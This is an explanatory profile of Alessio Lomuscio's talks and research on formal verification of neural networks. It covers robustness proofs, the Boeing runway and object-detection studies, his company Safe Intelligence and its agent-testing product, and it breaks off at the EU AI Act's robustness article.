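# Alessio Lomuscio's talks, interviews and public engagement on trustworthy AI

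## Who Alessio Lomuscio is and where he has spoken about AI

Alessio Lomuscio is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, where he leads the Safe AI Lab. He works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined set. He has held a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies since 2018, and in 2021 he founded a company, Safe Intelligence, to bring the research into industry. In talks and interviews he argues that testing cannot show that an AI system is safe, and that developers should add proofs about its behaviour before deploying it. He has spoken mostly to researchers and engineers, and much of the surviving record is abstracts and short quotations.

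### Neural networks, tests and proofs

Most of the AI systems he now studies are neural networks. Silverman explains in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, a feature for Imperial's general readers, that a neural network is a set of connected nodes in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node influences another. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule, called an activation function, to the sum. One common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An image enters the first layer as a list of pixel values, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the position of a runway. The weights are set by a training procedure, not a programmer, which adjusts them over a very large set of examples until the answers are mostly right.

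A network can have millions of connections, so an engineer can print out every weight and still not know what rule the network follows. Silverman quotes Lomuscio as calling such systems "huge, deep and inaccessible" and comparing them to black boxes.

Developers usually check software by running it on chosen inputs and seeing whether the outputs are right. Kim (2025), in *Machine Learning Verification*, a set of course slides from the University of Southern California, shows the weakness of such testing with a short function that should return the larger of two numbers but mistakenly always returns the first. The function passes Kim's three tests, on 5 and 2, 10 and −3, and 0 and −10, because the first number in each pair is the larger. It would wrongly return 2 for the inputs 2 and 5, but none of the tests covers that case.

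Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise, checkable statement of the requirement the system must meet. For Kim's function, the specification is that the result must be at least as large as both inputs. This must hold for all pairs of numbers, so a single counterexample disproves it. Verification of neural networks takes the same form. M. Pawan Kumar's summer-school session, announced in the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), treated the task as formally proving or disproving that a given network satisfies a given specification. If *f* is the network, *X* the set of inputs under study and *P* the set of acceptable outputs, the verifier must prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *P* for every *x* in *X*, or find an *x* for which it does not.

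A one-node network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose the node doubles its input, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1 for any input between 0 and 1. A tester could try 0, 0.5 and 1, get 0, 0 and 1, and still not know for certain about 0.73. The proof takes one line: if the input is at most 1, then twice the input minus 1 is also at most 1, and so is zero. Real networks combine very many such nodes, each with its own bend at zero, and the field's difficulty is doing this kind of reasoning at that scale.

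Another term that recurs in Lomuscio's talks is "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For a program that finds runways in camera images, the domain might include daylight and light rain but exclude snow. His abstract for an aerospace audience (IEEE, 2024) opens with the difficulty of ensuring that a machine-learning system performs well across its operational design domain. Somebody has to translate the domain's real-world conditions into a numerical specification that a computer can check, and a proof covers only what that specification captures.

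### From the logic of agents to neural networks

Lomuscio came to neural networks from logic. According to *Alessio Lomuscio*, a third-party profile on AcademicJobs, he earned a degree in electronic engineering from the Politecnico di Milano in 1995 and a doctorate from Birmingham in 1999, then held posts at King's College London and University College London before moving to Imperial in 2006. On his research page, *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio says his thesis was on formal epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Researchers use it to state exactly what each program or robot in a group knows, including what it knows about the others, such as that another robot has stopped.

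In the 2000s he turned to checking such statements automatically through model checking. In this method, a program takes a description of every state a system can reach and every step between those states, then determines whether a logical formula holds throughout. The main obstacle is the number of states, since ten agents with ten states each already have ten billion joint states. Between 2010 and 2017, by the dating on his page, he worked on ways around this, including abstraction, which replaces a large model with a smaller one that preserves the properties of interest, and parameterised verification, which aims for a result that holds for any number of agents.

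Robot swarms are a natural application because an operator may not know in advance how many robots will be running. He gave an invited talk on them to two computer science conferences in 2017. *Towards the formal verification of correctness and robustness of robot swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, contains a short account of the talk. He had raised the question of trust earlier, in his inaugural lecture at Imperial. In the abstract, reproduced in Imperial College London's *Can autonomous machines be trusted?*, he looks ahead to self-driving cars, robot babysitters and intelligent buildings, and asks whether people should trust such machines "to do no harm". He answered with a survey of model checking. Imperial's notice gives no year, but AcademicJobs dates the lecture to 2013.

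In his timeline, work on machine learning begins in 2015. The earlier methods needed a description of the system's states and rules, which an engineer could supply for a conventional program, but for a trained network only the weights are available. The group first aimed to prove properties of networks that recognise images or steer vehicles. By the time of Silverman's feature, the group had a grant from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. From 2020 to 2024, it focused on larger networks and more kinds of input.

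Since 2025 Lomuscio has listed his current theme as multimodal and agentic AI, which covers models that combine images with text, models that also issue commands to a robot, and systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers first developed these proofs on small image classifiers, but the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab now lists conversational assistants and agents that run business workflows among its applications.

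### The 2018 chair

The Royal Academy of Engineering gave Lomuscio one of ten Chairs in Emerging Technologies in 2018. Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies* put the award at £1.3 million over ten years. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* described it as lasting five years, renewable for five more, so the ten-year figure assumed a renewal. He still lists the chair on his page in late 2026, which suggests it was renewed. The Academy describes his work under the chair as developing mathematical methods for analysing and verifying AI systems, especially autonomous and robotic ones.

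Lomuscio described the research plan in Imperial's announcement. He would begin with guarantees about simple feed-forward and convolutional networks with various activation functions. In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every part of an image, and was at the time the standard design for computer vision. He would then move to larger networks and to recurrent ones, which feed part of their output back in and so retain information about earlier inputs. These are harder to verify because size and feedback both multiply the cases a proof must cover. Recurrent networks have since lost much of their importance to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and his page now lists vision transformers among the models he verifies.

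Lomuscio said of the programme, "I feel this is the question of the decade and next", referring to both artificial intelligence and computer science as a whole. In the same announcement, Imperial's press office wrote that many current and future systems "will be entirely impossible to verify" with existing results, and that this would become a barrier to adoption if it wasn't solved. Nick Jennings, then Imperial's vice-provost for research and enterprise, predicted that the research would "radically change the present landscape" and form a basis for certification, a regulator's formal approval of a system for use. Lomuscio's own forecast was more modest. He called the questions challenging and said that his group would have to develop the methods and then evaluate "their potential effectiveness".

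### The doctoral centre and the company

He took on a training role a year after the chair. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019) announced a centre for doctoral training that Imperial would run jointly with King's College London, with funding from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Descriptions of his post there vary. Silverman called him the Imperial lead, King's College London's *Professor Alessio Lomuscio* lists him as deputy director, and the speaker's biography in IEEE AESS's *Towards the assurance of AI-based systems via formal verification* calls him founding co-director. He has probably since stepped down. A February 2025 biography from I-X, Imperial's AI initiative, put the co-directorship in the past tense, and a more recent speaker's note from the University of Oxford names Francesco Belardinelli, also of Imperial, as deputy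 director.

His title at Safe Intelligence has changed too. He launched the company in 2021 as an Imperial spinout, according to Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, and IEEE AESS introduced him as its chief executive in 2024. By 20 February 2025, when Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025) announced new investment, he was chief technology officer and Steven Willmott had become chief executive. Since 2021, then, he has spoken about verification both as a professor and as the founder of a company that sells it.

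### Public appearances

The fullest records of him speaking are the video of his inaugural lecture and a podcast episode, DataCafé's *Deep Learning Neural Networks*. The episode includes an interview with him from 31 August 2021, though the hosts didn't finish recording it until February 2022. The episode covers how his group verifies networks with millions of adjustable parameters, and whether a proof can establish that a network has or lacks a particular bias, for example in lending.

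In the same year, he spoke at a Tommy Flowers Network conference on data science. The abstract in the network's *Data Science* describes the use of formal verification on AI systems as "largely unexplored". The organisers linked to a YouTube playlist of the event. In 2022 he gave a keynote in Berlin at SEFM, a conference on software engineering and formal methods. According to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Alessio Lomuscio gives keynote on Neural-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), he covered both halves of his career, from MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, to Venus and VeriNet, his lab's tools for neural networks.

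Three later talks have nearly the same abstract. He gave the first on 14 May 2024 to the aerospace society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, at the London office of the defence company QinetiQ and online. The I-X talk followed on 17 February 2025, and the third was a seminar on 21 March 2025 for two learned societies, the British AISB and the Italian AIxIA, which AISB (2025) announced three days earlier. The wording differs slightly. He promised the aerospace engineers he would argue that verification would unlock deployment "in the industry", while the AISB version refers to applications critical to society. The shared text suggests that he was restating a settled position rather than making three separate arguments.

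The web version of Silverman's feature on explainable AI is undated, but the print version is dated August 2019. The feature draws partly on a workshop held in April 2018, and in it Lomuscio refers to the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in March 2018 as recent, so some of his words may be a year older than the feature. The World Economic Forum has a profile of him that mentions an interest in the effects of AI on society and labour, but this does not prove that he has spoken at one of its meetings.

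His documented appearances and published statements date from about 2013 to March 2025. They end just as his research turns to agents and multimodal models. The evidence for that shift comes from his own page and his lab's.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2013 | Inaugural lecture, Imperial | University audience | Whether people can trust autonomous machines | Video and abstract |
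| 2017 | Invited talk, ICTCS and CILC conferences | Computer scientists | Verifying robot swarms | Written summary by Kouvaros and Lomuscio |
| April 2018 | Announcement of the chair | General readers | Research plan | Quotations in Imperial College London's report |
| August 2019 | Feature on explainable AI | General readers | Proofs about networks before deployment | Quotations in Silverman |
| Summer 2021 | Tommy Flowers Network conference | Conference participants | Verifying neural systems | Abstract; YouTube playlist of the conference |
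| 31 August 2021 | DataCafé interview | Podcast listeners | Verification methods, safety and bias | Audio and episode notes |
| 2022 | SEFM keynote, Berlin | Software and verification researchers | Systems that mix neural and symbolic parts | Summary by his lab |
| 14 May 2024 | IEEE aerospace seminar, London and online | Aerospace engineers | Assurance of AI systems; uses in aviation | Abstract |
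| 17 February 2025 | I-X research presentation, in person | Imperial researchers | Neural systems in safety-critical uses | Abstract |
| 20 February 2025 | Safe Intelligence funding announcement | Investors and companies | Making AI as dependable as other software | Quotation in Amadeus Capital Partners' release |
| 21 March 2025 | AISB/AIxIA seminar | AI researchers | Verifying neural systems | Abstract |

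## His technical case: why testing is not enough and what proofs add

Lomuscio's three talks of 2024 and 2025 make the same argument. In the abstract published by IEEE AESS, he calls testing "inherently limited in coverage" and, in several fields, expensive. He proposes proofs that cover the region around each selected input. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, can establish that a model is robust within that region to "infinitely many lighting perturbations" or to particular patterns of noise.

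Silverman illustrates the difference with an autopilot landing an aircraft at sunset. The example is Silverman's, not a quotation from Lomuscio. A test shows how the autopilot handles the light of one sunset, while verification is meant to cover every change in illumination a sunset could create. A verifier would need a numerical specification of the sunset. The simplest one adds the same amount, anywhere between two limits, to every pixel. A proof covers all of the infinitely many amounts in that range. It doesn't cover glare or a long shadow across the runway, because those change only some pixels.

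### Local robustness

Most of the proofs concern local robustness. Take an input *x*, such as a runway image, and a distance ε. A network is locally robust at *x* if

decision(*x*′) = decision(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ measures how far the changed image is from the original. In the Boeing studies described below, it is the largest change to any single input value. With ε = 0.01, each pixel's value may rise or fall by up to 0.01, independently of the others. A small greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 values. Testing every combination of just their highest and lowest settings would take 2 to the power of 12,544 tests.

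The definition doesn't require the network's decision to be correct, so a network that mistakes a vehicle for a person throughout the region is still locally robust. For this reason, researchers normally start from images that the network classifies correctly. The guarantee also covers only inputs within distance ε, and Boetius and Leue (2023) object in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that it leaves out inputs unlike any already known.

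For a classifier, the verifier works with a margin, which is the score of the current answer minus the score of a rival answer. The decision cannot change while the margin over every rival stays positive, so to prove robustness the verifier must show that the lowest margin anywhere in the region is above zero.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Many leading verifiers begin with bound propagation, which *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) describes. The verifier starts with the range of values each input can take. It uses these to calculate a range for every node in the first layer, then uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and so on until it has a range for the margin. The calculated ranges always contain every value the network can produce, which makes the method sound, but they may also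 contain values it can never produce. If the lowest calculated margin is positive, the proof is finished. If it is negative, the network may be fragile or the bounds may be too loose.

Here is an illustration with one input and two nodes, where ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x* − 0.5)  
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*)  
margin = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.2

At *x* = 0.5 the margin is 0.2. With ε = 0.1, *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so *h*₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and *h*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Combining the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂ gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.1, which doesn't show whether the network is robust. But that combination cannot occur, because *h*₁ is lowest when *x* is 0.4 and *h*₂ is highest when *x* is 0.6. Both nodes are positive throughout the range, so an exact analysis can replace them with their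 formulas. The margin becomes (2*x* − 0.5) − *x* + 0.2, or *x* − 0.3. Its lowest value is 0.1, at *x* = 0.4, so the network is robust.

With ε = 0.25, *x* ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. At *x* = 0.25, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 0.25, so the margin is −0.05 and the decision changes, which makes this input a counterexample. Tests at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.75 would all have passed, because the margin is negative only below 0.3.

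Keeping track of how nodes depend on *x* was enough here because neither node crossed its bend at zero. When one does, the verifier can split the problem into cases. If the constant is 0.3 instead of 0.2 and *x* runs from 0.15 to 0.85, bounding the nodes separately gives a lowest margin of −0.55. The first node bends at *x* = 0.25, so the verifier splits the range there. Below the bend, *h*₁ is zero and the margin is 0.3 − *x*; above it, the margin is *x* − 0.2. The margin is at least 0.05 in both cases, which proves robustness.

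Large networks need many such splits. Each node that might fall on either side of its bend can double the number of cases, so twenty of them could produce about a million. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, note that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Their verifier, Venus, translates the network and the requirement into linear constraints, with whole-number variables to record which side of its bend each node is on. It then passes the constraints to a commercial optimisation program, which searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds.

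The search can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Venus is complete, so given enough time it always finds a proof or a counterexample. In practice researchers set a time limit, and even a complete verifier gives no answer if it reaches that limit.

### Lighting, noise and blur

The number of quantities that can vary independently matters a great deal in verification. A uniform change in lighting has one, while noise has one for each pixel. Brückner and Lomuscio used this to verify robustness to camera shake, which blurs an image by mixing each pixel with its neighbours.

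Their method adds a layer in front of the network with a single input, *z*, that sets the strength of the blur. As *z* goes from 0 to 1, every pixel changes linearly from its original value to its fully blurred one. The verifier therefore has to examine one line through the space of possible images instead of a region with thousands of dimensions.

Brückner and Lomuscio tried this on a network with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 small photographs that the network classified correctly. For a blur over 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, at any strength up to 20%, they proved robustness for 46 images and found counterexamples for the other four. For 9-by-9 blocks, at any strength up to 100%, they proved it for 10 and found counterexamples for the other 40. Every query finished within the 30-minute limit. For comparison, they reimplemented an earlier method that covers every blur of a given size at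 once by letting each pixel vary separately. It failed to prove robustness for any image on any of the networks they tried.

The verifier also revealed weaknesses that a general accuracy score would not show. On three small networks that read handwritten digits, 36 of 45 cases were provably robust to the strongest 9-by-9 motion blur in one direction, but only 13 of 45 in another. These proofs cover every strength of blur but only the four chosen directions. Duong (2026), in the supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, reports counterexamples at angles between those four. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many images, but the properties chosen for proof are still a sample, much like a set of tests.

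### Changes of pose and background

Some changes to an image are hard to express as a formula over its pixels. When a person turns their head, for example, pixels change across the picture in ways that depend on the face. Lomuscio calls such changes semantic perturbations, and says in his talks that verifiers can handle them through a model's latent space.

A latent space is a compressed description of images that a generative model learns from examples. One part of the model, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns such a list back into an image. In a well-trained model, moving gradually through the numbers changes the image gradually. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, define three sets of latent points to verify:

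- A segment is the straight line between the encodings of two images, such as the same face looking left and looking right.
- An axis varies only the numbers that the model has learned to associate with one feature, such as viewing angle.
- A region includes every point within a set distance of one image's encoding.

Each set is continuous, so, as they point out, no amount of sampling from it can provide a guarantee.

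Earlier researchers attached the decoder to the front of the network and verified the two together. This made the problem much larger and made the result depend on the quality of the decoder's pictures. If the decoder couldn't draw a turned head, the verifier might wrongly report that turning the head made no difference. Hanspal and Lomuscio instead attach an encoder partway through the network, after the layers that pick out visual features, and design it so that it can run backwards. The verifier starts from a set of latent points, works back to the corresponding features, and checks only the remaining layers.

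They compared the approaches on 100 cases for a small network that classifies faces by gender, with the head turning from one side to the other. With the simplest decoder, the older approach proved 61 cases, taking an average of 6.8 seconds each. With the most detailed decoder, it proved none and left 58 undecided. Versions of the new approach proved between 88 and 99 cases, in 0.4 to 2.7 seconds each, and left none undecided. For a larger network that recognises three-dimensional objects from different viewpoints, the new versions proved 92 to 94 of 100 cases.

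The speed gain is clear, but the higher share of cases proved may not be entirely due to the verifier. Direct attacks, which search for failures without proving anything, also succeeded less often in the new latent spaces, so these spaces may contain easier variations. Results were much weaker for regions, where every latent number varies at once. The verifier could prove fewer than 10% of these cases, and only at a distance of 0.01.

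A proof about latent points covers a real head turn only if the latent space represents it properly. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this, and they measure it by experiment. They recommend the method for changes that are hard to define mathematically. Some changes of viewpoint have a formula, such as the way a flat surface shifts in the picture as the camera moves. *Publications*, the list kept by Lomuscio's lab, SAIL, includes a 2026 paper on verifying such changes. This kind of verification could suit runways well.

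### Using proofs in training

Lomuscio also proposes using verification while a model is still learning, an approach he calls robust learning. In the simplest version, which Kouvaros and colleagues suggested in 2021, developers add counterexamples from verification to the training data so that the network learns the right answer for each.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the network's answer on each example. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's output for the region around the example, much as a verifier does, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst case. This tends to make the finished network easier to verify, because training favours weights that give tight bounds. *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, 2025) combines verification with certified training for changes to the coarse and fine patterns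 that make up an image. The lab's 2026 papers include certified training against blur and changes of background.

In the abstract published by AISB, Lomuscio says he will argue that verification and robust learning can produce models that are "inherently more robust" than those produced by present approaches. Making a network more robust can reduce its accuracy, however. In the illustration above, raising the constant from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the network robust at every distance, but only because the margin is now positive for every possible *x*, so the network always gives the same answer. Certified training has to improve the worst case while preserving the network's ability to distinguish between inputs that need different answers.

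### What the Boeing studies found

All three talks mention work with Boeing on centreline distance estimation, object detection and runway detection. The abstracts don't name the papers, but two published studies by Lomuscio, his colleagues and Boeing researchers closely match the last two tasks. Both studies used Venus.

The object-detection study examined a network of roughly 100,000 nodes that labels colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Boeing trained it on vehicles and people, and it was supposed to report anything else, such as an aeroplane, as a novel object. Its label was required to stay the same under any noise up to ε. Venus could not handle the network at first, so Kouvaros and colleagues rewrote the translation into constraints to take advantage of how each node in a convolutional layer depends on only a few nodes in the layer before.

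The runway study, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), concerns a Boeing prototype that finds 16 points on the runway, including its four corners, in an image from a camera on the aircraft. A standard geometric method then compares these points with their known positions on the ground to work out where the aircraft is and which way it is pointing. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. It had to keep each of the 16 points on the same pixel when the image's brightness, contrast or noise changed.

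The 2021 paper also covers a much smaller network, which predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with another vehicle. Its input is eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of both. Here the requirement was that the predicted probability of collision stay on the same side of 75%.

| System and source | Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Running time |
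|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object labels (Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) | Noise, 0.0001 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 42 minutes per proof on average |
| | Noise, 0.001 | 6 of 20 | 2 | 12 | 45 minutes per proof; 81 per counterexample |
| | Noise, 0.01 | 0 of 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 minutes per counterexample |
| Runway points (Kouvaros and colleagues, 2023) | Brightness, ±0.0005 | 18 of 20 | 2 | 0 | Three-hour limit; averages not reported |
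| | Brightness, ±0.05 | 16 of 20 | 4 | 0 | Same limit |
| | Contrast, ±0.05 | 18 of 20 | 2 | 0 | Same limit |
| | Noise, 0.00000001 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | Same limit |
| | Noise, 0.001 | 0 of 20 | 8 | 12 | Same limit |
| Collision warning, safe cases (Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) | All eight numbers, 1.5 | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 | Under a second |
| Collision warning, collision cases (Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) | All eight numbers, 1.5 | 45 of 50 | 5 | 0 | Under a second |

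The runway study supports Lomuscio's point about lighting fairly well. Venus settled every brightness and contrast query, and it proved most of them even at the widest range. If the network's pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't specify, a change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. That is visible, but much less than the change in light over a sunset.

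The evidence on noise is weaker. On the same scale, one level is about 0.004, so every proof for noise across the whole image covers only changes smaller than one level. Venus did better when Kouvaros and colleagues confined the noise to small areas around the runway points. With areas of size 2 and noise of 0.01, it proved robustness for every image, but with areas of size 64 it proved robustness for none.

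The counterexamples may be the more useful result for an engineer. Many looked identical to the original image, and the researchers concluded that the network was likely to introduce errors into the aircraft's estimated position, though they did not calculate how large. Their requirement is strict because it fails if one point moves by one pixel, but the system shrinks each camera image so much that one pixel covers roughly 36 by 28 pixels of the original. In SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), Kouvaros named requirements for the whole system as future work. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), by a different group, takes a step in that direction by verifying all the points jointly, whereas the Boeing study treated them separately.

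The object-detection study has a different weakness. The network had labelled all 20 test images correctly, so the proofs show that some of its correct answers are stable, not that it is usually correct. Boeing set its thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%. The network also labels only whole images, whereas object detectors generally also mark where each object is. The lab published a verification method for detectors that do this in 2026.

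Neither paper reports results for a retrained network, so they provide no evidence for the robust-learning part of his case. The remaining use case, centreline distance estimation, resembles TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway or runway from a camera image and a controller steers the aircraft towards the centreline. A natural requirement would be that small changes to the image never change the estimated position by more than a set distance. Lomuscio's abstracts give no results for this task, and none of the titles that SAIL lists for 2024 to 2026 mentions it.

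## What he has told companies, policymakers and the public

Lomuscio's message to the public is known mainly from one interview, and his message to companies from talk abstracts and a press release. Other people at Imperial made the call for certification that accompanied his 2018 chair.

### The public: black boxes

Lomuscio told Silverman for the 2019 feature that deep learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, "operate like black boxes". Most of the other Imperial researchers in the feature wanted to make AI systems explainable. Seth Flaxman, a statistician, argued that EU data protection law might entitle people to know why a model refused them a loan. Francesca Toni, a professor of computational logic, was building film recommendation systems that give reasons for their suggestions. If a user rejects a reason, for example because they don't care who directed a film,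 the system gives directors less weight.

An engineer could use the proofs Lomuscio proposed to check that a decision is stable without knowing why the system made it.

In NIHR Imperial BRC's *Imperial experts answer key questions on the future of AI* (2023), Toni later distinguished two kinds of trust. People have extrinsic trust in a system when they trust what it does, perhaps because somebody has verified it, and intrinsic trust when they also trust how it reasons. She thought that medicine, finance and law need both. Lomuscio's approach, formal verification, mainly provides the extrinsic kind. For a refused loan applicant, it could establish that a £50 error in the stated income made no difference, but the applicant would still not know why the lender refused.

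### Companies: hardware, software and AI

Lomuscio tells companies that verification and robust learning would allow uses of AI that are now held back. He made this case to aerospace engineers in May 2024. In February 2025, he addressed investors and customers as Safe Intelligence's chief technology officer in the funding announcement from Amadeus Capital Partners. "Today we have reliable hardware and very dependable software," he said, adding that Safe Intelligence wanted to help society use robust AI as well.

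Steven Willmott, the chief executive, explained the comparison in the same announcement. He said developers test each component of a conventional program separately, and those tests give them confidence in the whole program. When a trained model replaces a component, they can no longer be sure how that part will behave.

By this account, software became dependable largely through testing, so the comparison alone does not show that AI needs proofs. A programmer can read ordinary code, see which inputs it handles in the same way, and test one from each group, but cannot identify such groups from the weights of a trained network. The case for proofs depends on this difference.

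The announcement also contains a claim about demand. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh, a partner at the lead investor, Amadeus, said that banks and insurers use complex models internally but avoid them in customer-facing or regulated work because they fear the models are not robust enough. Silverman repeated her statement in Imperial's report of the investment, and UKTN repeated it in *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m*. Her statement is the only source for the claim in all three reports, and she cited no survey and named no bank.

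Fear of fragile models is a plausible reason for caution, but there are others. Christopher Tucci, a professor at Imperial's business school, told NIHR Imperial BRC that IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment seemed to work well at one American hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, and much less well at another, MD Anderson. He said there were many explanations, including that doctors at MD Anderson wanted to understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment plan, which Watson could not give them. A robustness proof would not have provided that reasoning either.

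Lomuscio has a commercial interest in the argument that missing guarantees hold back AI adoption, because companies that accept it have a reason to buy what his company, Safe Intelligence, sells. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and he was calling for proofs before deployment at least two years before he founded the company. But almost all the evidence that verification would increase adoption comes from people who would profit from it.

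### What Safe Intelligence sells

Safe Intelligence raised £4.15 million in the February 2025 round, which Amadeus led. OTB Ventures joined as a new investor, and Vsquared Ventures invested again. At the time, the company was offering its software through an early access programme for companies in finance, transport, robotics and aviation.

The software works on neural networks and on decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It accepts images and tabular data, such as the fields of a loan application. Users build a library of the disturbances their model should withstand, and the verifier searches for cases where one changes the model's answer. A second process, which the company calls "robustification", then modifies the model to remove the weaknesses.

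The company's main example is lending, where it is concerned that an unexpected combination of inputs could change a decision. As an invented illustration, suppose a decision tree refuses an applicant only if their debts exceed 40% of their income and their bank account is less than 24 months old. One applicant has debts equal to 39% of their income and an account 25 months old, so the tree approves the loan. The lender wants the decision to stay the same if the debt figure changes by up to 2 percentage points and the account's age by up to 2 months.

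A tester who changes one value at a time finds nothing wrong, because the refusal rule applies only when debts are above 40% and the account is less than 24 months old. The verifier instead checks all the permitted changes together, with debts from 37% to 41% and account ages from 23 to 27 months. These ranges overlap with the refusal rule, so there is a counterexample: debts of 41% and an account of 23 months. If the lender allowed changes of only half a percentage point and half a month, there would be no overlap, and the verifier would have proved that no permitted change triggers the rule. Commercial models often combine hundreds of trees, so there are many more overlaps to check.

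The counterexample is not necessarily a fault. Any lender with a cut-off must refuse some applicants who only just miss it, so a useful lending model cannot be robust for everyone. The lender has to decide which differences, such as rounding in a declared income, should not matter and for which applicants.

The other intended use is in autonomous cargo aircraft. Silverman wrote that Safe Intelligence was working with partners in several industries, and gave the example of control systems that aviation companies are developing for these aircraft. He didn't name a manufacturer. At least one company in this market has avoided the problem by keeping machine learning off the aircraft. "We don't use AI on the airplane," Robert Rose, the head of Reliable Robotics, told NBAA, the American business aviation association. Developers can instead use machine learning on the ground to help design conventional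 algorithms that fly the aircraft. In March 2026 the City of Albuquerque Aviation Department (2026) announced that US regulators had selected it and Reliable Robotics for a pilot programme of autonomous cargo flights.

Rose's choice fits Lomuscio's view that companies keep learned models out of critical functions, but it also shows that a company can pursue autonomous flight without waiting for anyone to verify a neural network.

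Amadeus named no customers in the 2025 announcement and gave no results from a customer's system. Willmott said in 2026 that the company had worked with "quite a few" developers of product-support agents, but did not name any.

### A testing product for AI agents

Safe Intelligence's main news of 2026 was Spec27, a product that checks a different kind of system, AI agents. These are programs that are built on language models and can take actions such as issuing a refund. Spec27 generates tests and does not produce proofs.

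In the 2025 announcement, Amadeus said that some of the company's techniques would later apply to language models. About a year later, Willmott wrote in his launch post, *Spec27*, that formal verification techniques developed for images and tables "don't translate well" to applications built on language models, even narrow ones. He explained that the models and the range of possible inputs are enormous, and that the company testing an agent often cannot access the underlying model. Verifiers of the kind Lomuscio builds need that model's weights. Willmott added in a reply that a tiny change to the input can produce a very large change in the output.

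Willmott (2026), in *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet*, a talk to software engineers, explained what the company does instead. A customer first writes a specification of the agent's job. It can include:

- examples of correct answers;
- rules, such as never giving a discount above 10%;
- the vocabulary of the business, such as the destinations an airline serves;
- what users with different permissions may do;
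- how much variation the agent must tolerate, such as typing errors or rephrased questions.

The platform uses this to generate variations on the customer's examples. It measures how close each variation is in meaning to the original, so that the question does not change. For instance, "gross sales" must not replace "gross profit", though a general language model might confuse them. The platform then runs the agent on the variations and looks for failures. It also tries to make the agent break its rules, focusing on the areas where the agent has the most power to act.

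This keeps part of Lomuscio's method, because an engineer still has to state the requirement precisely and say which changes the system should withstand, but it doesn't provide the guarantee. Willmott acknowledged, when discussing the discount rule, that it is "pretty hard" to test for sure that an agent never breaks a rule. Lomuscio's objection that testing covers only some cases therefore applies to his own company's newest product, which offers better-chosen tests for agents while proofs remain a research problem.

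### Who called for certification

The policy message comes from the April 2018 announcement of the chair, in which Imperial College London's press office wrote that "a regulatory policy is required to certify autonomous systems" and AI systems more generally. Nick Jennings linked the research to certification "at government level", which he said would put the UK at the forefront of AI technology. Lomuscio's remarks in the announcement are about the research and do not mention regulation. He does not appear to have given evidence to Parliament, and he was not among the six Imperial researchers whom NIHR Imperial BRC interviewed for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

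European regulators have since begun to write the kind of policy that the press office asked for. Readers can check those texts to see whether the regulators want what Lomuscio offers.

### Robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans for this. Where appropriate, providers must also protect the systems against inputs that attackers design to make them fail.

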